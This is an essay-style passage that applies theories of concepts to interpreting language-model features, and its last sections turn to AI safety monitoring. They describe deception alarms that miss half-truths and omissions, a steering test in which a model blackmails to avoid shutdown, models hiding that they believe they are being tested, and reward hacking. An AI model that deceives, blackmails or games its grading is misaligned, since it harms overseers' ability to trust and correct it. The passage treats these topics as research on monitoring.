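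## Choosing and combining accounts when reading a feature

A researcher who tests one feature against every theory will probably get mixed results. A bird feature might respond more strongly to robins than to penguins, as a prototype would, and also lead to conclusions about eggs and nests, as a node would. Several philosophers deny that a single theory has to explain everything a concept does, so on their views these results don't conflict. Their proposals suit features that take part in many mechanisms at once.

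### An atom with other structure around it

Laurence and Margolis list eight things that theories of concepts try to explain: reference, acquisition, combination, quick categorisation, careful categorisation, two kinds of inference, and stability, which means that people can keep a concept while their beliefs change. No theory does well on all eight. Definitions explain combination but not quick categorisation, and prototypes do the reverse.

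They suggest that "structure" has covered four different jobs:

| Type of structure | Its job | Possible example for a bird feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-determining | Fixes what the concept refers to, and does so compositionally | Conditions that all birds and only birds meet |
| Non-semantic | Adds nothing to the content but explains something else | A prototype for recognising birds quickly |
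| Semantic but non-referential | Belongs to the content without fixing reference | A stereotype of birds |
| Sustaining mechanism | Keeps the concept connected to the things it refers to | Inputs from features for feathers and song |

The idea of a stereotype comes from Hilary Putnam, who thought that a speaker must know the usual description of a tiger to know what "tiger" means. The word's meaning would change if that description changed, but a speaker needn't believe the description, and it doesn't settle which animals are tigers.

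Only some links can count as part of a concept's structure. People will agree that birds are smarter than rocks, but that link is hardly part of the concept BIRD. Laurence and Margolis suggest counting only links that are nearly universal or psychologically necessary, and admit that this proposal is sketchy. For a network, a researcher could require that a link appear in many kinds of prompt and in retrained copies of the model.

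Some psychologists had divided a concept into a core and a quick procedure for recognising examples. They usually took the core to be a definition or a theory. Laurence and Margolis instead propose that the core is an atom, linked to a prototype and perhaps some theory. They judge this proposal by four jobs that psychologists had given to cores. An atom can combine with other concepts as well as a definition can. It does better at reference, since people can refer to birds while holding false beliefs about them, and it is stable for the same reason. It can't settle hard cases of categorisation, but perhaps only a person's whole system of beliefs can.

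If one direction takes part in many mechanisms, the direction would be the core, and the mechanisms would be the structure around it. The mechanisms could change separately while the direction still represented birds. The proposal's weakness is that it is hard to refute. Laurence and Margolis redefine atomism as the claim that single-word concepts lack the type of structure that determines reference, so an atomist can assign almost any link a researcher finds to another type. The best evidence against the proposal would be a direction that represents different things in different circuits, as Smith suspects some do.

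### Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

In *Doing Without Concepts* (2009), the philosopher Edouard Machery drew the more radical conclusion that psychologists should drop the word "concept" and use more specific terms. He says psychologists use "concept" for the knowledge about a category that people retrieve by default, whatever the context. But this knowledge includes prototypes, remembered examples and theories, which people process differently. The members of a scientific kind should share many important properties because of a common cause, and Machery argues that these three do not.

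Researchers can measure the difference in processing. In a simple prototype with five equally weighted attributes, an animal that lacks one attribute scores 0.8 and an animal that lacks two scores 0.6. In many exemplar models, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by a fraction. If the fraction is 0.3, for example, one mismatch reduces the similarity to 0.3 and two reduce it to 0.09. A mechanism that compares animals with stored examples in this way should respond much less to partial matches than one that uses the prototype.

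Machery's argument is about the knowledge behind a concept, not concepts as components of thoughts. If one bird direction fed a prototype mechanism, a memory for particular birds and a causal mechanism, Machery could accept the direction and still ask the researcher to describe the three mechanisms separately. If she found three directions instead, labeling them all "bird" would be the confusion Machery wants to prevent.

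Daniel Weiskopf, a pluralist, agrees that people use several kinds of representation and that context determines which ones they use, but thinks "concept" is still a useful scientific term. Others question whether people retrieve any fixed body of knowledge by default. Rosch herself wrote in 1999 that people create prototypes as they need them instead of storing them.

Another reply relies on what Agustín Vicente and Fernando Martínez Manrique call functional integration, meaning that pieces of knowledge about a category are connected in a way that affects when people can use them. Someone may treat tomatoes as vegetables when shopping and as fruit in a biology lesson. Machery takes such conflicts as evidence of separate concepts. But the same person can notice the conflict on reflection and decide that tomatoes are really fruit, whereas she has no reason to combine her beliefs about gold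 with her beliefs about water.

This reply seems right about tomatoes, and it suggests a test for networks. A researcher can ask a model for an immediate answer, then let it reason before answering again. If the mechanisms for typical attributes and for causal knowledge support different answers at first but influence each other during the reasoning, there is a good case for treating them as parts of one concept. The researcher also has to examine the model's internals, because the model might correct its answer just by recalling a sentence about tomatoes.

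### A label and what it gives access to

*Concepts at the Interface* (Shea, 2024) distinguishes two things that people call a concept: the representation that a person combines with others while thinking, and the store of information that this representation gives access to. Shea reserves the word "concept" for the representation and compares it to a plug-and-play device with a plug at each end. One plug connects to general reasoning, where any concept can combine with any other, and the other connects to specialised systems, such as those for perception, movement and emotion.

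For example, someone may wonder whether a chair will fit in her car. Her concepts of the chair and the car bring up images, she imagines turning the chair in various ways, and she concludes that it fits, which she can then use in her ordinary reasoning. Experiments suggest that people can learn something new this way. When psychologists asked people how far they could tip various glasses before the water spilled, those who reasoned usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass got it right. Many six-year-olds say that a grain of rice weighs nothing, but change their minds when they imagine a grain tipping a small see-saw made of card.

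Shea explains the separation with pointers from computer science. A timetabling program can contain a pointer to the number of students on a course and an instruction to divide that number by 15 and round up to get the number of seminar groups. The program looks up the number of students only when it calculates the number of groups. If there are 17 students, the result is two groups. Shea prefers the word "label" to "pointer", partly because specialised systems can process information where it is stored instead of sending it to a central processor.

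This account works well for a direction that has many roles. The label stays the same while each task draws on different information, so a bird feature could help answer questions about both migration and roast chicken. But interpretability researchers identify a feature by its direction, whereas for Shea, labels on two occasions belong to the same concept if they connect to the same store, even if the store has changed bit by bit in between. On Shea's view, one concept could therefore have different directions on different occasions, and one direction could serve different concepts, like the reusable tags that some researchers think models use for binding.

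Feature directions may not be arbitrary enough to be labels in Shea's sense. If the directions for robins and sparrows are close together because the birds are similar, the directions themselves carry some information. That makes them more like the "semantic pointers" in Chris Eliasmith's model of the brain, which are compressed versions of the information they point to. Shea developed his account for deliberate human thought, so applying it to a network is an extrapolation.

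A researcher could test this by leaving the bird feature active but blocking the links through which it brings up facts about birds. The model should then have trouble saying whether a bird would fit through a letterbox. It should still conclude that Pip is a dax from "All the birds on the list are daxes" and "Pip is a bird on the list", because this reasoning works the same way for any category. She can use the J-lens to check that the model represents Pip as a bird. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that this tool showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably when they fitted a separate map to each cluster of activations and mostly ignored the clusters that gave poor readings.

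### One bird feature on every account

Suppose that a researcher has a feature labelled "bird" and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Average strength on robins, penguins and bats | 9, 6 and 1 |
| Strength on robins without input from features for feathers, wings or song | 8, 7 and 8 |
| Strength at "the animal" after a passage reveals that an apparent bat is a swift | 7 |
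| Share of the feature's active tokens on which a probe detects ANIMAL | 60% |
| Correct answers about birds' size and eggs, before and after blocking links to facts | 95% and 55% |
| Correct syllogisms about birds, before and after the same change | 96% and 95% |

A cut-off of 3 would separate the penguins from the bats, so the graded strengths don't rule out a definition. But if having feathers were a necessary condition, the feature should have switched off when she removed that input. A prototype can explain both results. The swift is a problem for a prototype that lists only visible attributes, though a prototype theorist could add having bird parents to the list and give it a large weight. The theory-theory predicts the result for the swift. It also predicts that the model's explanations will change if she replaces the bird feature with a bat feature, which she hasn't tested. To look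 for stored examples, she would need animals that differ from familiar birds in one, two and three respects.

If the probe is reliable, the results count against containment, because ANIMAL is missing on 40 per cent of the tokens. An inferential link could still exist, so she should check whether the model infers that the creature is an animal when a question requires it. An atomist can accept every result in the table. Laurence and Margolis could treat feathers, wings and song as parts of a sustaining mechanism, and the difference between robins and penguins as non-semantic structure. Machery would ask whether one mechanism produced both that difference and the response to the swift. A pluralist would ask whether the mechanisms' outputs converge when the model reasons for longer. The last two rows support Shea's account, because the model can still reason with BIRD after losing access to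 many facts about birds.

The linked atom and Shea's label are hard to tell apart in ordinary use, but they would differ if retraining suddenly replaced all the model's stored information about birds while birds still activated the same direction. For Laurence and Margolis, the concept could survive this, because its identity doesn't depend on that information. On Shea's criterion it presumably wouldn't, because the label would now connect to a different store.

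The same feature would need these tests to decide between all the accounts:

| Account | What it predicts | Measurement | Result against it | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Active on all birds and nothing else, because fixed conditions hold | Change one condition at a time | Stays active when a supposed condition fails | Blaming vague boundaries for gaps that the SAE caused |
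| Prototype | Several attributes add up, and none is necessary | Estimate each attribute's weight | One attribute decides every case | Treating any graded activation as typicality |
| Exemplars | Near matches to familiar birds count far more than partial ones | Compare adding and multiplying rules | Fixed weights predict the strengths equally well | Treating the top activating texts as stored examples |
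| Theory | Causal facts outweigh looks and support explanations | Disguise stories, then swapping features | A swap changes descriptions but not explanations | Taking one right answer about origin for a theory |
| Atom | Content survives the loss of any conceptual link | Cut links one at a time | Cutting a link stops it representing birds | Treating a latent that never splits as an atom |
| Parts | ANIMAL is present whenever BIRD is | Probe for ANIMAL and replace it | BIRD occurs without ANIMAL | Taking the SAE's sum for the model's own |
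| Node | BIRD leads to conclusions, even if ANIMAL is inactive | Steer, then ask questions | Steering changes no conclusions | Taking association for inference |
| Linked atom | Reference stays fixed while uses vary | Test the feature in several circuits | It represents different things in different circuits | Counting every link as structure |
| Separate kinds (Machery) | Prototypes, examples and theories have separate mechanisms | Disable one and test the others | One mechanism does all three jobs | Taking one label for one mechanism |
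| Pluralism with integration | Mechanisms may conflict at first but can correct each other | Compare quick and considered answers | They never influence each other | Taking one quick mistake for a second concept |
| Label (Shea) | General reasoning survives the loss of stored facts | Block the facts and test syllogisms | Reasoning fails along with the facts | Taking the stored facts for the concept |

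### What a deception alarm assumes

Which account a researcher accepts affects what she can safely do with a feature. Suppose that a company finds a feature labelled "deception" and wants an alarm to go off whenever a model deceives someone. If the feature works like a definition, a fixed threshold is enough, because everything above it is deception and everything below it is not. With these invented strengths, a threshold of 5 would fail badly:

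| What the model is doing | Invented strength | Is it deceiving anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that its code passed a test that it failed | 9 | Yes |
| Answering "The tests are in the folder" to hide that it never ran them | 4 | Yes |
| Leaving a failed test out of a report | 3 | Yes |
| Writing a thriller about a con artist | 7 | No |
| Refusing to write a fake reference | 6 | No |

The alarm would catch the outright lie but miss the true but misleading answer and the omission. We should expect this if the feature works like a prototype, since these are less typical cases of deception. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch all three, but the thriller and the refusal would still set off the alarm. Tests on obvious lies alone would not reveal the missed cases, so the company should test the alarm on half-truths, omissions and other atypical cases.

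The false alarms are a different problem, which a better match with the concept DECEPTION wouldn't solve. A person uses that concept when she reads a detective story or decides to be honest, and she can mislead someone without thinking of it as deception. A feature could therefore represent deception perfectly and still be a poor sign that the model is deceiving anyone.

If the feature is a node, the researcher has to look at its connections to find out what it does. For example, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two active features for green. Similar texts activated both features, and both promoted words for green. But suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature's strongest connections led to features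 for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

Laurence and Margolis discuss a similar problem in pigeons, which can learn to sort photographs with cars from those without. It seems wrong to say that a pigeon has the concept AUTOMOBILE, even if it picks out almost the same things as people do. One possible difference is that the human concept is linked to the concept ARTEFACT. Two features can likewise be active on the same texts but have different effects.

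Goel, Kauvar and Turner also collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one changed the model's answer. They gave another Claude model information about the features and asked it to rank them by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
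|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual evidence for labels was therefore only slightly better than guessing. Downstream features helped, but the ranking was still often wrong, and ten groups is a small sample.

They then tried the method on features for desperation, in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting out of desperation, while the others were linked to discussing it. Strengthening that feature led the model to blackmail, and strengthening the others did not. This result is preliminary, but a deception alarm needs the same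 distinction between acting and discussing. Its designers should look for a feature that leads to false or misleading statements, and check that suppressing it makes the model more honest.

### Checking a model feature by feature

Some plans for AI safety depend on such alarms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists real-time monitoring and audits for unsafe cognition among the uses of interpretability. The most ambitious version would check every entry in a complete catalogue of features, which Smith criticised in 2024. A reviewer could perhaps check features one at a time if they are definitions or atoms. But if they are nodes, a harmless-looking feature could contribute to deception through its connections, so the reviewer would also have to check combinations. A catalogue of 10,000 features contains almost 50 million pairs.

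Large interpretability teams have moved away from complete catalogues. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress as they go. Lindsey attributes Anthropic's similar change partly to models now doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of attacks by Anthropic's models on real computer systems also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

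For these purposes, researchers can partly avoid the question of what a feature means. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its grading. A probe trained on examples of the behaviour needn't rely on a feature's label. But if all the examples are typical, it may miss unusual kinds of cheating, just as a prototype would.

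In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace separate labels with descriptions. They train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. A description can also specify who is deceiving whom, which a label like "deception" can't. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so an auditor who reads that a model plans to deceive a user still has to check this another way. She could change the part of the activation that seems to represent the plan and see whether the model then tells the user the truth.
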